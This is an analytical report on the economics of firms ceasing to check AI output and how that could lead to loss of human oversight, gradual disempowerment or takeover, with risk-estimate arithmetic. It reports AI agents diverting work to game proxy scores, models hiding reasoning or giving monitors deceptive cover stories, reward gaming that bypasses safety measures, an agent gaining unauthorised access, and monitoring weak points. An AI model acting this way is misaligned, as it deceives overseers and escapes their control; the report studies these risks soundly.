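The first part is the owner's profit multiplied by *m*, the share that people expect to keep after any economy-wide disaster. The second part is the proxy score, where ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score and *b*₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. The agent diverts capacity until diverting one more unit would lose as much through lower profit as it would gain through a higher score.

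Scarcity discourages agents from diverting more of their capacity. As they divert more, less useful AI work remains, and each remaining unit is worth more to production. With Pinter's illustrative values, the last unit of useful work is worth 0.20 when agents divert nothing and about 0.35 when they divert half their capacity. An agent therefore gives up more by diverting further. Part of this effect comes at workers' expense, because firms with less useful AI work want fewer employees, which lowers wages and makes the remaining AI work more profitable.

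A shared risk of disaster weakens it. The more capacity all agents divert, the more likely they are to cause a disaster that destroys much of the economy's output. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' proxy scores, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to them and they divert more. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster destroys 99% of output. By the model's formulas, agents would divert about 1.4% of capacity without this risk. With it, three levels of diversion are consistent with what agents expect one another to do.

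| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profits people expect to keep | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% |

Each of these is an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone. The levels of 3% and 87% are stable, meaning that small errors in what agents expect die away. At 35%, small errors grow, so it acts as a tipping point between the other two. An economy with the same technology and agents could therefore end up with very little diversion or a great deal.

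The good outcome could also disappear altogether. Pinter's illustration uses a ψ of 0.023. If ψ rose above about 0.027, an increase of roughly 18%, only the high-diversion equilibrium would remain. ψ would have to fall below about 0.017 to rule that equilibrium out. A modest deterioration in how AI agents behave could therefore be hard to undo, although the model doesn't specify how an economy would move from one equilibrium to the other.

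### Would owners buy too little verification?

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification that makes their agents less inclined to divert. Extra verification raises wages, which brings back some of the diversion, so owners don't necessarily buy too little verification. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off.

For example, suppose firms have 100 units of capacity and agents divert 6, leaving 94 for useful work. If the firms bought only 98 units and used the savings to cut diversion to 4, they would still have 94 units for useful work, and the lower diversion would reduce the risk of disaster. Firms that act alone have little reason to do this, much as they have an incentive to free-ride on common tests, but here each firm neglects everyone's safety.

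The result gives some support to rules that tie the growth of AI capacity to spending on oversight, but it depends on the structure of the economy. In a version with two industries, Pinter finds that a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, because more AI in one can raise prices in the other and draw its agents back to useful work.

### Where the numbers came from

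Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert, so Pinter asked AI models for plausible values. He collected 12 sets of answers from models labelled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, but couldn't verify the versions. With their central answers, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, the chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and there is only one equilibrium. The feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

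These reassuring figures are weak evidence. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion was largely an input, since he asked the models how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Kim and colleagues found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so 12 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 12 independent estimates. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios, out of 36 in total, also imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

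The central answers also describe a disaster in which people lose between 10% and 20% of their income. That would be a severe recession, but milder than the catastrophes that catastrophic-risk estimates cover. Even if the answers are accurate, they therefore provide little information about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### What if the agent doesn't care about profit?

Prices restrain the agent only because it values its owner's profit. Pinter suggests that it might do so because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. This is plausible for an agent that needs a continuing budget from its owner, but less plausible for one that expects its owner to replace it soon or that can get computing power elsewhere.

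The model's results are sensitive to this assumption. Halving the weight an agent puts on profit has the same effect on its choices as doubling ψ. In the illustration with three equilibria, the low-diversion equilibrium disappears if the agent puts about 15% less weight on profit.

The results are just as sensitive when the values come from the AI models. With Claude's first set of answers, agents divert about 2% of capacity and the chance of a disaster is 0.2%. If the agents put 10% less weight on profit, the formulas have them diverting about 7.6%. If they put half as much weight on it, they divert about 37% and the chance of a disaster rises to 3.7%. If they put no weight on it, they divert everything, because a higher return on useful work gives them no reason to do it.

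Prices can therefore restrain an AI that is slightly misaligned, but not one that is indifferent to its owner's interests. An owner who wanted to rely on prices instead of checks would first have to check the AI to find out which kind it was.

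## How could unchecked output lead to a loss of human oversight?

Human oversight is lost when people can no longer detect or correct what AI systems do in important matters. A firm that stops checking its AI's invoices hasn't lost control, because it can start checking again next week. Skipped checks lead to a loss of oversight only if they become hard to reinstate, in important work and across many firms at once.

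*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to review while leaving fewer people who know that work well. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and firms can monitor the systems constantly, which human employees wouldn't tolerate.

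For the gap to become permanent, hidden errors would have to build up and people would have to lose the skills to find them. Firms would also have to depend on systems they can't replace, and the institutions that might intervene would have to rely on the same systems.

### From hidden errors to dependence

Hidden errors build up only while they arrive faster than people find them. Suppose 100 unnoticed errors enter a firm's systems each month, and ordinary use exposes 10% of the errors present. The total levels off at 1,000. If the firm drops a check and the inflow doubles, the total levels off at 2,000. But if the errors are so obscure that use exposes only 1% of them a month, the total reaches 10,000 even at the original inflow. The dangerous errors are therefore those that do no visible damage for a long time.

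Later checks can interrupt the build-up, because code and documents stay on file and newer AI can review them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports such a test on the company's own past code, which found that its automated reviewer could have stopped about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai. Later review is less useful when the output has already had its effect, as with a drug that a patient has taken.

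People also have to remain able to judge what a check turns up. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but they fit the warning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. Skills could then start to decline before the automation begins, in addition to any loss from reduced junior training.

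People can lose a skill and still control the work that once required it. Most programmers can't write the low-level instructions that a processor runs, but they control their software well enough because the compilers that produce those instructions rarely make mistakes, and a few specialists can investigate when they do. A society might similarly need only some experts in each field, and a government could pay to keep them in practice even if no firm would. Losing skills would lead to a loss of oversight only if nearly all of that expertise disappeared and AI reviewers were a poor substitute for it.

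A firm can become so dependent on AI that it is unable to correct a fault it knows about. Anthropic thinks that AI increasingly lets 100 people do work that used to take 1,000. Suppose a company with 100 employees uses AI to produce $10 million of work a month, and the AI develops a fault that costs the company $2 million a month. Without the AI, the employees could produce only about $1 million of work a month. Switching it off would save $2 million a month but lose about $9 million, so the company leaves it running.

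Switching to another supplier's model might not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Moving a whole company's work also takes time. A firm could prepare by keeping an older version of its model, a second supplier or enough staff to do its essential work. But a fallback costs money every month and earns nothing until something goes wrong, so competition discourages it for much the same reason it discourages checking. Regulators could require fallbacks, as they could require checks.

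The last step requires the most to go wrong. Any one capable institution could prevent the loss of oversight, so courts, legislatures, auditors and foreign governments would all have to fail. A regulator that uses the same AI as the firms it supervises may miss the same errors, and it may also lack the will to act. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens, and that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also argue that institutional failures wouldn't be independent, because the same economic pressure would weaken every institution. That makes a joint failure more plausible, but it doesn't show that every institution would fail.

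### Losing influence without any plot

In the gradual version of the argument, no AI system needs to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, so they must keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

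In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages, then grows tenfold while the wage share falls to 6%. Total wages are still 60, so workers as a group are no poorer, but their share of income has fallen by 90%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy. If their prices rose tenfold, the same wages would buy a tenth as much of them, and some people might be unable to meet basic needs.

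Skipping checks speeds up this gradual process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps far enough to become uncompetitive. But checks alone wouldn't stop the process. People could confirm that every invoice and loan decision was correct while the economy as a whole stopped serving them. Continued checking would therefore do less to prevent the gradual version than the abrupt one.

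People might keep their influence by owning the AI companies or by voting for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues accept that both could keep people well off, but expect people to lose their role in economic decisions anyway. Retired people have a great deal of political influence without working, but they are only a partial counterexample because they live among workers whom the state still needs. Even the worst regimes in history depended on human labour. That dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. The disagreement is largely about whether votes and property rights would survive if states no longer needed human labour, and there is no precedent to settle it.

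A related objection is that aligned AI systems would do little harm even if no one checked their output. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. If every owner faces competition and tells a perfectly obedient AI to maximise profit, the combined result may be something no owner wanted. This is the externality problem again, on a much larger scale, and governments already use taxes and rules against smaller versions of it. So the reply holds only if the growth of AI also weakens governments' ability to use those taxes and rules.

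Two scenarios from before ChatGPT are the main forerunners of this account. In the first half of Christiano's 2019 essay, AI systems pursue measurable goals, such as reducing reported crime, without necessarily preventing crime. People patch the measures as they notice problems, but the patches work less and less well, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Critch's 2021 production web scenario has a starker ending, in which automated companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. In this scenario, competition among companies is enough to cause that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues extend the reasoning to states and culture to try to explain why governments wouldn't stop the companies in time.

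### Taking control from unsupervised positions

In the abrupt version, misaligned AI systems use the access people have given them to take control. The second half of Christiano's essay describes an early form of this, in which training might produce systems that seek influence. Such systems would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. People would eventually lose control during a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, when many automated systems failed together and people could not recover.

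Growiec and Prettner give a more recent account of why AI systems might behave this way. Developers train models on human feedback across many kinds of task, and by default this is expected to produce forward-looking agents that maximise reward by any means. Almost any open-ended goal also gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones.

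Unchecked output could lead to a loss of human oversight only if an AI has aims that go beyond its task, conceals them, and holds a position from which it can gain power that people can't take back. Skipping checks makes concealment easier and may leave the AI with more access than anyone intended, though it doesn't give the AI those aims. An AI that runs a payment network or grants permissions to other AI systems has far more means of gaining power than one that writes unread marketing emails. A small number of positions may therefore account for most of the risk, which makes the total share of work that goes unchecked a poor guide to it. This also makes the risk easier to reduce. A firm can leave an AI's output unread and still deny it the power to change its own permissions.

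The Hugging Face break-in had some of these features, because an OpenAI agent gained access it should not have had and OpenAI was slow to notice. But people could still investigate and respond.

Checking routine output is also different from overseeing dangerous capabilities. If an accounting firm stops reading its AI's work, the developer can still test whether the same model can attack a power grid, so unchecked routine work does not always make catastrophe more likely. But these tests may be becoming less reliable. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Mills's (2026) sources say, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the most advanced internal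 models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a deceptive "cover story". A model that does this could pass a test without being safe.

Alignment matters more in the abrupt version than in the gradual one. An aligned AI wouldn't try to take control even if it were unsupervised, so anyone confident that AI systems will be aligned can largely dismiss the abrupt version. But that confidence is hard to justify. A misaligned AI trying to keep its position would also behave well, so good behavior is weak evidence of alignment. Developers also replace their models often, and they need new evidence for each one.

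### When the unchecked work is AI research

Unlike an error in an unread contract, which stays in that contract, an error in how a developer trains its next model can reach every firm that uses the model and affect the models it helps to build. The distinction between routine output and dangerous capabilities is also weaker for developers, because their routine output includes the code that trains their models and the tests that are supposed to show the models are safe.

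By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If an engineer once spent an hour a day reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight hours a day. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if it can't keep up. Boonstra (2026) describes the same shift from writing to reviewing on a team at Google.

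AI's role in research is growing quickly too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much of the work AI does and how well people oversee it. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. A separate copy of Claude rated how automated each task was, so the figures depend partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

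The same release shows that people look at very little of the agents' activity. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Around 50 of the highest-priority transcripts go to a person.

Human review at this scale depends almost entirely on how well the AI ranks the transcripts. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts show serious misbehaviour. If the ranking were perfect, all 50 that people read would be serious cases, but if it were no better than chance, people would find about one every 20 weeks. Serious cases that the system never flags would not reach a person, and the published numbers don't show how many of those there are. This may be a good way to sample transcripts, but it lets the kind of system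 people are trying to oversee choose the sample.

People still set the direction of most research, and one experiment shows both the value and the limits of that role. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so someone who had checked only the score would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

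Faster progress also requires more oversight. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up its research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If the rate has doubled, a safety test that takes six months to design will be used on models that are a year's progress, at the old rate, beyond those it was designed for.

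Outsiders can check this work only as far as the developer allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But competition, which also gives firms a reason to drop internal checks, limited what the public could learn from this external one.

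METR's access has nevertheless made a difference. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful if a developer can cross it without noticing. Outsiders without METR's access may do even worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

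Some people building advanced AI doubt that they can control it. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is better evidence of what staff believe than of what the models can do. Neither company's published response denied the concerns. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests.

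The companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and careless customers, but it would not address unchecked AI research, and it would remove millions of outside users who might notice a fault. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Developers could interrupt this process in several ways. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep lists of what each AI has permission to do, record AI systems' attempts to subvert controls, and recheck past work to see how many errors human review missed. A developer that slowed down alone might lose its lead, which is one argument for agreements between developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Claude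 writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that Anthropic has called for a global pause mechanism. Unlike evaluators and permission lists, which need only the developer's consent, a global pause needs rival companies and governments to agree.

### Would failures give enough warning?

The most natural objection to this whole sequence is that small failures would cause alarm, and firms and governments would bring back the checks long before anything became irreversible. There is evidence for this. After outages caused by AI-written code, one employer in Chen and Stratton's interviews began to require a senior engineer's approval. The Hugging Face break-in led to several bills in Congress within months. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of a recent model's training for more security work.

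A warning helps only if people can notice the failure and respond before they lose the ability to correct it. Suppose firms double their use of an AI every six months, and a fault takes two years to show. By then they rely on 16 times as much of its work as when the fault arose. If the remedy needed a law like the SAFE AI Act, most of whose measures would take 18 months to start, use would have grown 128-fold before the law took effect. A fault that shows within a week causes no such problem. The objection is therefore strong for ordinary errors in fields with fast feedback, such as software, and much weaker in fields where feedback is slow.

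Christiano suggested in 2019 that people might not respond seriously until they had a clear warning, and that if they fixed small failures well, they might never have a medium-sized failure to warn them. A developer that tries to fix a model by penalising only the misbehaviour it can see may also teach the model to hide it. Mills describes how models trained through trial and error get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, sometimes by bypassing safety measures.

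The hardest case is an AI that deliberately gives no warning. Growiec and Prettner describe a danger that builds up quietly after a takeover, or a misaligned AI that acts only once it gains a new capability. They conclude that people can't rely on trial and error, because they can't try again after losing control. But such an AI would have to hide its aims consistently, and researchers have caught weaker models misbehaving clumsily. EleutherAI also found that newer audits uncover misbehaviour that older ones missed in the same model, so some concealment eventually fails. Whether this continues depends on whether audits improve as fast as the models do.

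If people lose oversight gradually, there may be no accident to learn from. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic output to grow and technology to advance while people lose influence, so the usual economic measures would look good. A fall in workers' share of income would be one sign of trouble, but people could easily mistake it for the ordinary effect of a useful new technology.

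## How much should this change estimates of catastrophic risk?

Someone who comes to expect firms to stop checking AI output has a reason to raise their estimate of catastrophic risk. The size of the increase depends on how much danger the checks would have prevented and how much of the decline in checking their estimate already assumed. Existing surveys measure neither, so any figure for the increase depends on assumptions.

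### What recent forecasts measure

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities.

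| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Respondents explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Lapsed checking could contribute to the gap of 8 percentage points in the last column, but so could every other difference between the scenarios, so the gap isn't an estimate of the effect of lapsed checking. The question also excludes disempowerment that people survive.

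The same survey asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Deploying AI without checking its output could easily cause such errors, so the argument about checking may be more relevant to harm on this scale than to catastrophe. Such an event could also serve as a warning, and some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

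Estimates vary widely depending on who gives them. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, of which AI contributed about 3 percentage points. Those forecasts may be too optimistic, since nobody will lose points for wrongly predicting survival. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

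They had adapted that question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it used four versions of the question, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The answers therefore varied mostly because the researchers disagreed, rather than because the wording differed. An older exercise, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

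Estimates from AI models vary much less. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers, like those Pinter collected from AI models, are far from independent, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk also asked for the most likely primary cause, which was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%. Each answer could give only one cause, but the two can work together. For example, competition could lead firms to drop the checks that would have caught a misaligned AI.

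In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the plan with the most political will and safety effort, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. This is the nearest thing to a forecast with and without safeguards, but safety effort includes much more than checking output, and the estimates are one researcher's judgements.

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of firms no longer checking AI output. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. A worked example can still show which assumptions matter most.

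### What lapsed checking could add

Suppose there is an 80% chance that firms deploy powerful AI widely, and a 20% chance that such AI is misaligned. If it is, the chance of irreversible harm is 30% without checks and 5% with them. V is the chance that checking lapses where it matters. The risk is then:

risk = 0.8 × 0.2 × [V × 0.3 + (1 − V) × 0.05]

The risk is 2.0% if V is 0.3, and rises to 3.6% if the economic argument persuades someone to raise V to 0.7. All these numbers are illustrative, and the next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

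| Assumption | Risk when V is 0.3 | Risk when V is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Checks barely work (0.25 in place of 0.05) | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Misalignment is less likely (0.05 in place of 0.2) | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Misalignment is more likely (0.6 in place of 0.2) | 6.0% | 10.8% |

In the second row, the total risk is higher than at the starting values, but the firms' decision hardly affects it. If AI is too far ahead of people for them to check it, the danger exists whether or not firms stop trying. The argument matters most where checks would have worked. So someone who was counting on checks has more reason to raise their estimate than someone whose estimate is high because they think nobody can reliably check a superhuman AI.

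This also weakens the link between the argument's first and last premises. As AI gets further ahead of human reviewers, firms have more reason to drop human checks, but those checks would also have caught fewer problems. The protection lost stays large only if effective ways to check remain, such as proof checkers or AI reviewers with different blind spots, and firms or developers fail to use them.

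A few critical systems may account for most of the risk, so V isn't the same as the share of work that no person reviews. At the company that moved code review to AI, that share rose from 11% to 32% of changes, but V didn't necessarily rise by the same amount.

V in the formula should be the chance that checking lapses when the AI is misaligned, which may differ from the chance that it lapses in general. Suppose checking would lapse in 70% of cases overall but in only 40% of those where the AI is misaligned, because some of its misbehaviour alarms people. V is then 0.4, and the risk is 2.4% rather than 3.6%. If the AI hid its aims well, most of the difference between the two chances would disappear.

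The formula leaves out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require misalignment. Including it would raise the total, but probably by a similar amount whether V is high or low.

### Where competition enters Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) breaks the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

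| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Building AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
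| 5. This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He made this estimate in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. In his sensitivity tests, low and high values for the premises gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

The incentives to skip checking affect several of Carlsmith's premises, though checking isn't a separate premise. Under premise 3, he expects that externalities and competition could lead some developers to release a system they know might be misaligned. Under premise 4, he expects less responsible developers to use risky systems first, and others to come under pressure "to do the same, or get left behind". Premise 5 depends on whether people can correct the problem in time, which is harder if nobody has been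 checking.

He doesn't treat competition as decisive. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum standard. He also expects warning signs from weaker systems and strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar failures.

These numbers limit how much the argument about checking could add. If premise 4 were certain, the total would rise from 5% to 7.9%. If premise 5 were certain as well, meaning that people never corrected anything in time, the total would be about 20%. Raising premise 4 from 65% to only 80% gives 6.3%. Updating premise 1 adds more than that. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that 65% now looks too low for this premise, and raising it to 95% gives a total of 7.5%, even if the estimates that depend on checking stay the same. Weaker testing before release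 could also raise premise 3, so the total could exceed 20%.

Multiplying a chain of probabilities can bias the result downward. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true, and so may rate the later ones too low. People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises are false, which makes the product a lower bound. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that asking how people could avoid catastrophe, instead of how they could reach a state in which it is extremely unlikely, may lead to estimates that are too low. The formula with V has the same weaknesses.

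### Counting the same argument twice

Someone whose estimate already includes competitive pressure can easily count it twice. Suppose they accept the formula's starting values and already think there is a 60% chance that checking will lapse, which gives an estimate of 3.2%. If the economic argument persuades them that the chance is 70%, their estimate should rise to 3.6%. But if they treat the argument as new and raise their estimate by 80%, as in the move from 2.0% to 3.6%, they get 5.8%.

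Many published estimates probably already account for some of this competitive pressure. Carlsmith cites Gwern's essay on tool AI and Christiano's *What failure looks like*, two of the main early statements of the argument, so adding the full effect of competition to his estimate would count it twice. Survey respondents rarely explain their assumptions. An AI researcher who answered 5% in 2023 may have assumed a race between companies or may never have considered one.

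One way to avoid double counting is to make two new estimates, one assuming that checking continues where it matters and one assuming that it lapses. With the starting values, these are 0.8% and 4.8%. An overall estimate of 3.2% is 60% of the way from the lower figure to the higher, so a person who holds it has been assuming a V of 0.6. They should change their estimate only if the evidence supports a different V.

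The evidence could also support a lower V. Chen and Stratton found that labour spent on code review rose by about 43% after firms adopted AI agents, which suggests that firms had not already given up human review. This is weak evidence about V, though, because a catastrophe wouldn't start in most of that code.

An increase of one or two percentage points seems reasonable for someone who broadly accepts the starting values and had never considered why firms might stop checking. A few tenths of a point is more appropriate for someone whose estimate already assumed fierce competition, and no change at all could be right. Someone who thinks the chance of misalignment is well above 20%, and that checks would usually catch it, should make a larger change.

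### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner set out the possible futures as a tree with four branching points. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂, and people can no longer interfere. If it takes over, it is misaligned with probability p₃. Even an AI with good goals at first may turn out, with probability p₄, to be non-corrigible, meaning that it won't correct those goals when they prove harmful. Either failure leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so:

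p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The tree has three good outcomes. If transformative AI never arrives, life goes on much as before. If it arrives but doesn't take over, the economy grows faster, though human decisions still slow that growth. If it takes over and its goals are both good and correctable, the result is "cornucopia", with explosive growth and no risk of extinction from AI.

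Competition affects p₂ in Growiec and Prettner's tree, because it is one of their reasons for expecting people to hand over decisions. The tree assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, so raising p₂ by a given percentage raises p(doom) by the same percentage. In the formula with V, some risk remains even when firms keep checking, so total risk rises less than proportionally with V. The quantities p₂ and V also measure different things, because a firm that doesn't read its AI's work can usually still switch the AI off.

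Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. They offer made-up values that roughly reproduce the total risk figures well-known people have quoted, and warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Two of their examples show why knowing someone's total isn't enough to work out how much the argument should change their estimate.

| Example | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | p(doom) if p₂ rises by 0.2 |
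|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 26% |
| AI certain to arrive, takeover unlikely | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 33% |

Two people with these views would report almost the same p(doom). If both raised their probability of takeover by 20 percentage points, one should raise their p(doom) by about 7 or 8 points and the other by 13.

### How much risk is worth accepting?

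Growiec and Prettner ask how high a p(doom) a planner acting for all of humanity should accept, but they don't predict p(doom) itself. If the planner avoids a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year with no extinction risk from AI. If the planner allows one, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but everyone might die at once. In their main case, the planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year.

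The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which a parameter called θ controls. The benefit people get from consumption *C*, measured in multiples of what they need to survive, is:

u(*C*) = (*C*^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of *C*, which has no upper limit. Going from 100 times subsistence to 10,000 times doubles the benefit, from 4.6 to 9.2. When θ is 1.5, the benefit can never exceed 2. It is already 1.8 at 100 times subsistence, so limitless wealth would add only about a ninth. A planner with a θ of 1.5 therefore has little to gain from explosive growth, while extinction would destroy nearly all of the possible benefit.

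The middle column of the next table shows the published results for the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction. The last column shows the results of the same formulas with a different value for today's consumption.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If people now consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
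| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. They conclude that the planner should reject transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. If θ is 1 or less, the benefit of consumption has no ceiling, and this conclusion can reverse. They point out that the few leaders who will probably make the decision may be much less risk-averse than most people.

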